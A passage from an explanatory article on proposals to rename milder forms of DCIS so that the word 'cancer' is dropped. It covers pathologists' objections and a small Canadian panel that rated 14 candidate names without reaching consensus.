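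Pathologists have a more practical objection. Two samples from the same tumour can have different grades, and a doctor quoted in CAP Today's *Experts debate the pros and cons of a ‘noncancer’ nomenclature change* asks whether the report should then call part of the tumour cancer and part of it not. Such a report might well confuse patients more than the current wording does. In a survey by a society of specialist pathologists, 82% of 196 respondents opposed removing the word "cancer".

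### Fourteen names and no agreement

Even people who dislike the current name may not agree on another. In 2024, Lyons and colleagues asked 17 Canadian women who had had DCIS and 20 professionals, mostly doctors, to rate 14 possible names for its milder forms. After two rounds, no name had received the required rating of 6 or 7 out of 7 from at least 80% of the panel.

Some of the panel found names such as "abnormal cells" too vague. One woman thought they could give patients "a false sense of security", and one professional thought they did not sound serious enough. Others objected that any name containing "cancer" would alarm people. One of the women did not understand technical words such as "neoplasia", so the proposed name "neoplasm" might also confuse patients.

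A long phrase about abnormal cells still confined to the breast duct came closest to success, though it is more of a definition than a name. Of those who rated it, 81% of the women and 74% of the professionals supported it. If all 35 people in the second round rated it, those percentages amount to 27 votes, one short of the 28 needed. The panel was therefore less divided than "none of 14" suggests, although it was too small to represent Canadian patients or doctors in general.

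The panel agreed more readily on what doctors should explain. It wanted doctors to use plain language, make clear that DCIS is not invasive breast cancer, and tell women how likely DCIS is to return or spread. More of the women than the professionals (88% against 63%) wanted to share the results with the bodies that set medical names. One professional wrote, "Let us not rebrand DCIS but just provide more specific educational resources." But better explanations take time, and only 53% of the professionals wanted longer appointments to discuss women's concerns, compared with all of the women on the panel.
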